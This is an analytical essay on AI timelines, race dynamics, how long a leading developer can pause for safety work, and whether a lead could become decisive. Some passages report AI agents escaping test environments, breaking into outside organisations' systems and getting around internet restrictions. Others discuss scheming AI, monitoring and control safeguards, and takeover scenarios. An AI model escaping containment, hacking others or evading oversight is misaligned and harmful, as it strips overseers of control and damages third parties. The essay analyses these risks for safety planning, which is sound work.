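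Four years later, some of the predictions behind the table look good. Campos gave an 85% chance that, if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would get there first. Today's front-runners fit that prediction, although he ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely builders and didn't mention Anthropic. He also gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030, where "strong" meant something like forcing companies to isolate their best models during training. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which doesn't go that far. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, President Trump opposed even a voluntary slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed and several rival companies supported.

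The advice against publicity is now the most outdated. In 2022, Campos worried that governments would hear about the power of AGI and join the race, but he limited the advice to a time when they knew little about it. That condition no longer holds. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

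Corporate governance has had some quick results, but a company can limit work that depends on its consent. In 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, which led to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. No law could have produced such an investigation as quickly. But Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

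It is too soon to judge the predictions for after 2030. Campos thought China had about a 35% chance of catching up by 2035. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about seven months behind, and saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

The table's main weakness is its single cut-off. "Before 2030" covered both AGI in 2023 and AGI in 2029, which left very different amounts of time for slow work. Campos gave undergraduate outreach a low priority on short timelines, but a student reached in 2022 could have four years of study and work behind them by now. Little more than three years remain until 2030, so the case for giving outreach a low priority on those timelines is now much stronger.

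### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, partly because people are forecasting different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and Kokotajlo's July forecast are about the automation of AI research. The last two forecasts in the table are about much broader abilities. One, reported in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The other, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), comes from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

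| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026, since revised | Full automation of AI research | Median: end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Before METR's report | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
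| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April to May 2026 | AI beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median: 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could take over AI research in 2028 and still need many years to match top experts in most other jobs, at least if takeoff is slow. The panel's median also excludes the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For safety work, the automation of AI research is usually the better deadline, because people may be unable to control the speed of progress after that. A forecast of AGI in 2050 therefore doesn't mean that funders have 24 years to prepare.

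Wording affects forecasts even within one survey. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines could automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. It isn't clear why the gap is so large, but the gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind. The survey also had a 10% response rate and probably included too few people from the leading companies. *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later.

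The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their date earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Recent progress has also been faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the last 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight, although a good record over 18 months doesn't prove that someone can predict when all AI research will be automated.

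### How the dates moved to 2027

A simple model from the AI Futures Project shows how such dates are calculated and why they change so easily. It starts with coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and expected this gain to double every five months. He guessed that an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, would correspond to the automated coder milestone, when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

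Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 4 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, shortens the forecast from 21 months to about 13. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the forecast by about eight months.

In November, METR's report gave forecasters a reason to think that AI helps more than they had assumed. It found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR thought that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems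 develop their own successors.)

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks this down. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work:

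speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, speeding up algorithms by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model reported an average of about 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and didn't see the unredacted version.

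Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given that less than a 4% chance. They then extended recent trends in several simple ways, most of which led to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's researchers. They also ran their full model using only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027. All six of them now consider 2027 likely, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

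These forecasts are less independent than they look, because they draw on the same report. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on why progress sped up, and the employees were estimating their own productivity. Human researchers still run the process, and AI mostly assists them. The public models alone would also fit one large jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with little change of pace otherwise. The blogger thezvi rejects that reading in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* because Anthropic's newer internal models continue the steeper trend, but outsiders can't test those models.

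In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that if the report is right, timelines should clearly be shorter, because AI is helping more than he expected and improving faster. He is less sure what it means for takeoff speed. The size of the revision is also a reason for caution. A team that gave something less than a 4% chance three months earlier may have learned a lot from its mistake, but its new forecast could also be overconfident. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A strategy that takes five years to pay off would have gained and lost support several times before anyone could finish it.

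### Working with a range of dates

The break-even point from Forethought leaves out how likely each scenario is. With the probabilities included, work for short timelines does more to reduce takeover risk when

p(short) × risk reduction on short timelines > 1.3 to 1.5 × p(medium) × risk reduction on medium timelines.

For someone who considers short timelines half as likely as medium ones, work aimed at short timelines must achieve 2.6 to 3 times as much to be equally worthwhile, compared with only 0.65 to 0.75 times as much for someone who considers them twice as likely. Forecasters disagree enough to produce such differences. Redwood Research gave just under 30% to full automation by the end of 2028, while Lifland and colleagues now consider something very similar likely in 2027 alone. Most people's probabilities will affect the decision more than Forethought's estimate of how good each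 future would be.

People often respond to this uncertainty by doing urgent work first and postponing slow work until they know whether there is time for it, which leaves less time to use the results of the slow work. For example, if a five-year training programme starts in 2028 instead of 2027 and full automation comes in 2035, its first researchers will have two years to work before then instead of three. Waiting is sensible for work that produces results soon after it starts, because someone can still start it later. Forethought also warns that putting off all long-timeline work has a downside, though it notes that researchers who prepare for short timelines can move to other problems if they turn out to have more time.

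Shorter timelines also make it harder to justify waiting for the perfect version of a project. Campos imagined a funder who badly wants a certain organisation to exist, but has found founders who are good rather than ideal. Waiting two years for better founders may be best if twenty years remain, but could use up most of the organisation's useful life if only three remain. A critic replied that gambling on imperfect founders looks good mainly to people who are too sure when AGI will arrive, because a badly run organisation can do harm for a long time if AGI comes late. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of possible dates, but thought that an individual has to choose a deadline and work towards it.

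This division seems reasonable, since a funder can pay for company safety work and a training programme in the same year, while most people have one job. Two people who agree on every probability can still make different choices, depending on how soon they can help. A senior engineer at an AI company may be able to help next month, so 2027 is a useful deadline. A 17-year-old can't do much before the end of 2027 and may as well prepare for the futures in which there is time to finish a degree.

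People's actions can also change the dates. The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Lifland and colleagues published theirs with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If that happened, T would grow, and training students or building a safety field in China could then pay off.

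## How much safety work a developer's lead can pay for

A company that is six months ahead of its closest rival can stop improving its AI and do safety work for about six months before the rival catches up. But it can waste that lead, for example by stopping before anyone knows which safety work is needed, or by not stopping until its AI is already out of control.

### A race in which safety costs speed

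*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, whatever precautions the other teams took.

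Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e, enmity, is how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

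The calculation is easiest when everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so that is roughly what it can expect to gain by winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking the leader isn't worth the extra danger as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

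The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the lead. It raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. For n teams that know each other's capabilities, and with μ at least as large as e, the chance of disaster is

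(μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ / (e(n + 1)) + 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, this gives 1/12 − 2/3 + 1, or about 42%. The table shows this result and others derived from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, all with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
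| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

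Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions in it. A team that knows nothing about its position gains little by cutting safety, and doing so makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to take risks. AI companies publish test scores, so they know a good deal about each other's progress, although they can keep their newest models secret.

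In the model, reducing enmity (for instance by building trust or sharing discoveries) and merging teams can both make a race safer without changing anyone's lead. The model is less useful for deciding how a company should use its time, because each team chooses its safety level once and knows exactly how safe that makes it, while a real company has to decide month by month without knowing how much danger remains. Δ / e is also only the level of safety that a lead allows, and a careless leader might choose a much lower one.

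### A plan for a lead of up to a year

*AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence together, but the AI Futures Project also released a draft alignment roadmap for a company that can rely only on its own lead. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the roadmap, had assumed a lead of two to nine months in his original Plan C for this situation. The roadmap widens the range to one to twelve months and assumes that even responsible leaders will lean towards continuing development.

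The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the company's research staff more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job.
2. **AI-assisted safety work** follows, while the company continues to improve its AI. The systems are now very useful for research, but they are also capable enough that scheming (secretly working against their developers) becomes a serious concern.
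3. **The pause** uses most of the lead. The company stops increasing the general capability of its AI and works on making it trustworthy and good at safety research.
4. **After the handoff**, AI systems develop their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions, using what is left of the lead.

The preparation phase may already be over at the most advanced companies, because Cotra's estimate of perhaps ten times as much research work is well above a factor of three. If that estimate is right, how much safety work a developer's lead allows in the later phases is now a near-term question.

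In the second phase, the company relies mainly on safeguards that should work even if its AI is untrustworthy, such as monitoring and limits on what the AI can access. The most important goals are to stop AI systems from tampering with their successors and from sabotaging safety research. Meanwhile, researchers study models they have deliberately made to misbehave, and develop tests of whether an AI does good work on questions whose answers people can't easily check.

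The company should also put some of its AI's work into gaining more time. AI systems could help develop technology for verifying international agreements, for example, or help the company show governments how dangerous the situation is. If this persuades a government to hold back the company's rivals, the company will have more time for safety work.

### Why the pause comes late

The roadmap recommends that the company wait to pause until its AI is capable enough to take over safety research and strategy, even if it can't yet be trusted to do so, because a month of pausing should then produce much more safety work than a month of pausing today.

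One estimate in the roadmap assumes that

speedup of safety research = (speedup of AI research)^0.6.

When AI makes AI research labour 3 times as productive, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast. When AI makes that labour 15 times as productive, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast. A five-month pause would therefore produce about 10 months' worth of ordinary safety research at the earlier point and 25 months' worth at the later one. Safety research speeds up less because its questions are more confusing and its results are harder to check. The exponent relating the two speedups is only a guess, and the advantage of pausing later shrinks if AI is worse at safety research than assumed here.

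Waiting also lets researchers study systems closer to the ones they will have to trust, but it helps only for so long. Once AI can do the research, people's ability to understand and check it will probably limit progress more than the AI's capability does. A more powerful system would then add danger without adding much useful research.

The argument for a late pause relies on the assumption that the danger before the pause is fairly low. If the company loses control of its AI in the second phase, the months it saved are useless.

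The company also can't spend its whole lead on the pause, because the AI systems need time after the handoff to make their successors safe and deal with rivals. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* guesses that AI systems that start out well aligned and competent would have a better than 90% chance of managing this with about a month's lead. By that guess, a company with a six-month lead could pause for five months, and one with a one-month lead couldn't pause at all.

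That 90% is conditional. The pause is meant to get the AI systems off to a good start, and five months may not be enough. Redwood Research also expects that nobody will understand well how much time the AI systems need, so the company will have to divide up its lead based on a guess.

If a company pauses for too long, its AI may be too weak to deal with a rival in the little time that remains. The company would then have to spend more time building a stronger system, which would be harder to trust.

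In some situations, the company should slow down before reaching the usual stopping point:

- Its safeguards may stop working sooner. Even then, the roadmap would accept some danger early on to save time for preparing the handoff.
- It may have enough time to pause twice, although this is unlikely with a lead of a year or less.
- Its rivals may depend on copying its work. Suppose that a Chinese company makes progress mainly by stealing American models, and that the American companies have agreed among themselves to slow down. The Chinese company then slows down as well, because it has nothing new to steal, so the delay costs the Americans almost nothing.

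### Why the plan could still end in takeover

The roadmap describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan. A few months of work, even with a lot of help from AI, probably can't show that a system is safe to trust with everything. The company might go ahead despite a substantial risk because waiting would let a less careful rival overtake it.

Suppose making the handoff safe would take human researchers 25 years and the company has three months. Its AI would have to do the work 100 times as fast as people. Having people check every step would be far too slow, so the company would have to trust much of the work before anyone understood it. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* accepts this and thinks it plausible that a company should hand over trust despite a serious chance that its AI is scheming, because the alternatives are worse.

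The safety methods could also fail. If researchers notice and still have time, they can try something else. If they don't notice, the company will end its pause overconfident and hand over control to an AI that is working against it.

Real companies will probably do worse than the plan. Greenblatt and his co-author expect them to increase capability too quickly and never deliberately decide to hand over control. The AI systems would come to act too quickly for people to follow, and control would pass to them without preparation.

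The roadmap mentions a way for a company to do more safety work than its lead allows. The company could stop improving its AI, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that it gives to whoever is in front. This would also show governments that the company took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and his co-author call this "self-immolation" and doubt that any chief executive would agree to it. The plan also works only if the new leader uses the research.

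### Saving a lead or slowing now

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that extra time is most valuable in "crunch time", the period shortly before anyone deploys AI that could cause an existential catastrophe. Safety research should be more productive then, and companies can apply it to the systems that matter. A company that slows down too early uses up the lead it will need in that period.

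He thought it would be bad for one safety-conscious company to slow down alone in 2023, because the company would delay dangerous AI slightly, fall behind, and leave decisions about the most dangerous systems to less careful rivals. He also thought it would be bad for all the leading companies to slow down together then, because they would lose their joint lead over everyone else. He thought it would be great for the same companies to slow down together in crunch time.

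A temporary pause can also shorten crunch time, because progress may be unusually fast after the pause ends. Suppose, for illustration, that companies pause for six months and then make up four of them by working faster. Dangerous AI arrives only two months later than it would have without the pause, and people have less time to study the last few systems developed before it.

This argument relies on the leaders being more careful than the companies trailing them, and on somebody recognising crunch time when it comes. Stein-Perlman expected AI systems with nearly dangerous abilities to give about a year's warning. One commenter asked which signs would count, and another thought crunch time had already begun with GPT-4. Someone else doubted that better AI would help with the hardest safety research, since people need to be experts themselves to judge work they delegate to assistants they can't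 trust.

A more recent reply comes from an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Tom Reed. The guest argues for slowing down now because developers can notice and try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but may have no second chance after a serious alignment failure. He thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI development substantially. The economic cost might also be modest, because people have hardly begun to make full use of existing models.

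Stein-Perlman's advice to wait was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. If AI could take over AI research in 2027, as the forecasts in the previous section suggest, the year of warning he expected has probably started. Someone who accepted his whole argument in 2023 could reasonably want the leading companies to slow down together today. The argument still counts against one company slowing down alone, at least if its rivals are less careful.

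A developer that saves its lead for later may also lose it. When Stein-Perlman was writing, OpenAI's GPT-4 was in the middle of the longest period that any recent model has spent at the top. OpenAI could not have kept that lead until 2026 by choosing not to use it.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time a model led was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Seven weeks probably understates how long companies lead, because a company can stay in front by replacing its own best model.

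The companies' ranking does change, though. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI losing its position to Google and then to Anthropic, before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked among the top models again in April.

Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses this rate to convert differences in score into time for some of the strongest models released by June 2026.

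| Company | Model | Score | Time behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |

By this measure, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was too small even for the shortest case in the roadmap, and the measurement isn't precise enough to show that OpenAI was ahead. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to about ten months of progress. The errors for different models are probably correlated, so the comparison may be more precise than this interval suggests, but a difference of 0.3 points is still too small to justify planning a pause around it.

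A lead on the index can also disappear much faster than the trend implies. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it scored almost 3 points more than OpenAI's best model, GPT-5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that suggests a lead of two and a half months, but OpenAI passed it with GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days. OpenAI must have been far along with that model when Gemini 3 Pro came out, so a company that plans its safety work around its rivals' public models may badly overestimate how much time it has.

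The gap between the United States and China is larger and has lasted longer. Epoch AI found, in data through December 2025, that American companies had made every model at the top of the index since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Alibaba's model in the table also trails by 7 months, which suggests that the gap had changed little by the middle of 2026. The AI Futures Project's summer estimate was the same.

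A company can't tell how long it can pause from a percentage gap in model performance. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, based on Stanford University's AI Index. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's model scores only 5% less than GPT-5.5 Pro, which corresponds to a lag of about seven months.

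Even when people agree on models' scores, they can disagree about how many months long a lead is. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier American model with exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. Among the American models that set a new top score, one can compare the Chinese model with the nearest one above it or the nearest one below it, or one can fit a smooth trend. For Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, the nearest above is Gemini 3 Pro, from six months before, and the nearest below is GPT-5 Pro, from more than seven months before.

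The choice of method can make a bigger difference than this. Epoch AI also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, or four months. Converting 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year instead gives nearly seven months. A company that planned a pause around a seven-month lead but had only four months could lose its lead partway through.

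The relevant lead may also depend on the danger. In hacking, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The roadmap focuses more on the ability to automate AI research. General test scores may be a poor guide to that ability, and they exclude models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's lead in automating research could be larger than it appears from its public models, or Anthropic might have no lead.

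### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public rules for how it handles dangerous capabilities, and it no longer commits to pausing if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

One can defend this with Stein-Perlman's argument that if a careful company stops while a careless one is level with it, the careless company gets to build the most dangerous systems. The race model supports the same conclusion, since a leader with almost no lead can do almost no safety work without falling behind. But when every company in the model reasons this way, with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.05, the winner has a 95% chance of causing a disaster, even though no company could do better by being more careful alone.

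The new condition matters a lot because close races are normal. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI on Epoch's index in June, which would hardly count as a significant lead, so the promise would have given people little protection when they might have needed it. If Anthropic was further ahead with its internal models, outsiders couldn't have known and would have had to trust the company's judgement of whether the condition applied.

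Such a promise also gives a company a reason to judge its lead insignificant whenever a pause would be expensive. Having an outside group judge the lead could reduce this problem, but the group would need access to unreleased models at several competing companies.

### What the pauses of 2026 were for

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. It stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it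 was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, it announced that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses look mainly like responses to incidents. A company following the roadmap would decide when to stop based on how capable its AI was, pause for most of its lead, and use the time to find out whether it could trust the AI with further research. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their systems misbehaved, and focused on containing those systems better. The summer pauses also affected only part of each company's work and ended within weeks. OpenAI's September pause comes closer to using a lead for safety work, because it was broader and its end depended on better safeguards rather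 than a fixed date.

A pause uses up some of a company's lead, whatever the reason for it. A two-week pause is short compared with a 12-month lead, but about twice as long as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch's index in June. Both companies paused some work that summer, so neither necessarily gained much on the other, but rivals that didn't pause may have gained on both.

Some people at these companies wanted to slow down for broader reasons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. In June, before the incidents, Anthropic had warned that the world might need a coordinated pause because AI could start to improve itself faster than people could control it, The American Bazaar reported. Neither statement commits a company to giving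 up any of its own lead. Anthropic would lose much less of its lead in a coordinated pause than by slowing down alone, because its closest rivals would stop too.

The time available for safety work depends heavily on whether the leading American companies pause together. On the June figures, OpenAI could have paused alone for about a week before Anthropic caught up. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all paused together, they would have had about seven months before the best Chinese model caught up, assuming that nobody stole their work and that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

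## If one developer reaches superintelligence first

A company with a lead of a few months can use that time for safety work. Some writers think the lead could also give the company lasting power over everyone else, because the first developer to reach superintelligence might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. If they are right, most of the value of safety work comes from changing what that developer does.

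### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument that a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next.
2. The leader starts this process first, so its lead in capability grows even if its lead in months doesn't.
3. The gap in capability becomes large enough for the leader to dominate everyone else.
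4. The leader acts on its advantage before its rivals catch up or a government stops it.

Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later. Measured in months of ordinary progress,

capability gap = lead × average speed of the leader's research during the lead.

If AI makes research go 10 times as fast, a developer three months ahead of its rival has a lead equal to 30 months of research at ordinary speed. At 100 times, the same three-month lead equals 25 years.

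Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that if AI systems in 2030 need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people. The project could have them design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political campaign.

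Each step is open to doubt. Mateusz, who examined the case for an AI race at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that nobody knows how much AI can speed up AI research or what would limit it. In Cotra's formula, 100 times as much research work makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast if computing power for experiments stays the same. A three-month lead would then equal 30 months of ordinary progress in algorithms, a tenth of the 25 years above.

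Rivals could also close the gap by copying. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and a thief who copied the leader's newest model would catch up almost at once. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate is good evidence that leads have been hard to extend so far, but weaker evidence about a time when AI does most of the research, because a rival might then have only days to copy what it now copies over months.

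Even a very large gap may not let one side dominate the other. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but didn't get the political outcome it wanted. Another example is the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have met attempts at contact with violence. Mateusz admits that this comparison is loose, since industrial countries have little to gain from the island. In all these cases, the stronger side also held back some of its power, so a developer or an AI that didn't care how many people it killed would need a smaller advantage.

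States may intervene before the leading developer can act. Its own government could take over the company or force it to share its systems, and a rival country could try sabotage or even a military strike. But a government takeover might only transfer control from a chief executive to a president.

The argument matters for planning even if only part of it is right. Strategies change as soon as one developer is so far ahead, even for a few months, that nobody else's AI could stop what its systems do. Someone can also doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage and still expect a catastrophe soon. As Mateusz notes, an AI might be able to take over, or cause chaos, without being able to help make one country's values prevail.

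### Which work gains and which loses

If one developer is far ahead, its internal governance affects nearly all of the remaining risk. Internal governance includes who can approve a training run, whether safety staff can stop one, and who can remove the chief executive. The values the company trains into its models also matter more, because there would be no comparable AI with different values to keep those models in check.

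Transparency becomes more important when one company is far ahead, because that company is harder to judge from outside. When several companies release similar models, people can guess what an unreleased model can do by looking at the others. A company far ahead has no comparable competitors, and it may keep its best systems for internal use. Outsiders would then need reports, inspectors or information from employees even to learn that it was ahead.

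People outside the company can still help by doing exportable research, which is safety research that another developer can easily adopt. For example, a monitoring method might qualify if it works with any large model, but it wouldn't if it only works with its inventor's own training data.

Safeguards on trailing developers' models lose most of their value for preventing AI takeover. They still matter for other dangers, since a weaker model could help someone make a biological weapon. Slow rule-making is also less useful if one developer reaches superintelligence before an agency has written its first rules. A law already in force when takeoff begins might still help, for example by protecting employees who report dangers.

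| Work | One developer far ahead | Several developers level |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance of the leader | Affects almost all of the risk | Affects one company's share of it |
| Values of the leader's models | Could shape the whole future | Other companies' models may act as a check |
| Limits on who commands the models | Essential | Useful, but rivals offer some protection |
| Exportable research | Has to reach one company | Has to reach every company, above all the careless ones |
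| Safeguards at other developers | Little effect on takeover | Essential, because any of them could cause a disaster |
| Common rules | Probably too late unless already in force | Valuable, because they also bind careless companies |

All of this is much easier if the winner wants to be careful.

### Ten people inside a careless winner

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguishes four situations, or regimes, that people working on safety might face:

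- In the safety case regime, developers are so careful that the overall risk would be minimal if all of them acted this way. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that a company's AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if the systems try fairly hard to get around the safeguards.
- In the rushed reasonable developer regime, the company cares about safety but is in too much of a hurry to be thorough.
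- In the rushed unreasonable developer regime, the company is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the existential war regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers defeat as bad as AI takeover, so it should accept far more danger.

Shlegeris doubts that competition will leave room for the safety case regime. He worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. He instead considers an unreasonable company where ten employees are seriously concerned about misaligned AI. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take the possibility of scheming seriously.

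The ten can do the same kinds of work as a responsible company. They can collect evidence of danger to increase political will, put safeguards in place, or do alignment research to make the company's AI as safe as possible to trust with further work. But they have little political capital. Shlegeris imagines that staff at the company can start projects without much permission, as at many start-ups, and that the ten keep their jobs because leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

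Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources and not get in the way of other teams. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The company will drop any safeguard that makes another team's work harder, so the group of ten has to handle anything complicated itself. He argues for research on AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if the AI is trying to get around them, partly because many control methods let a single team handle most of the complexity.

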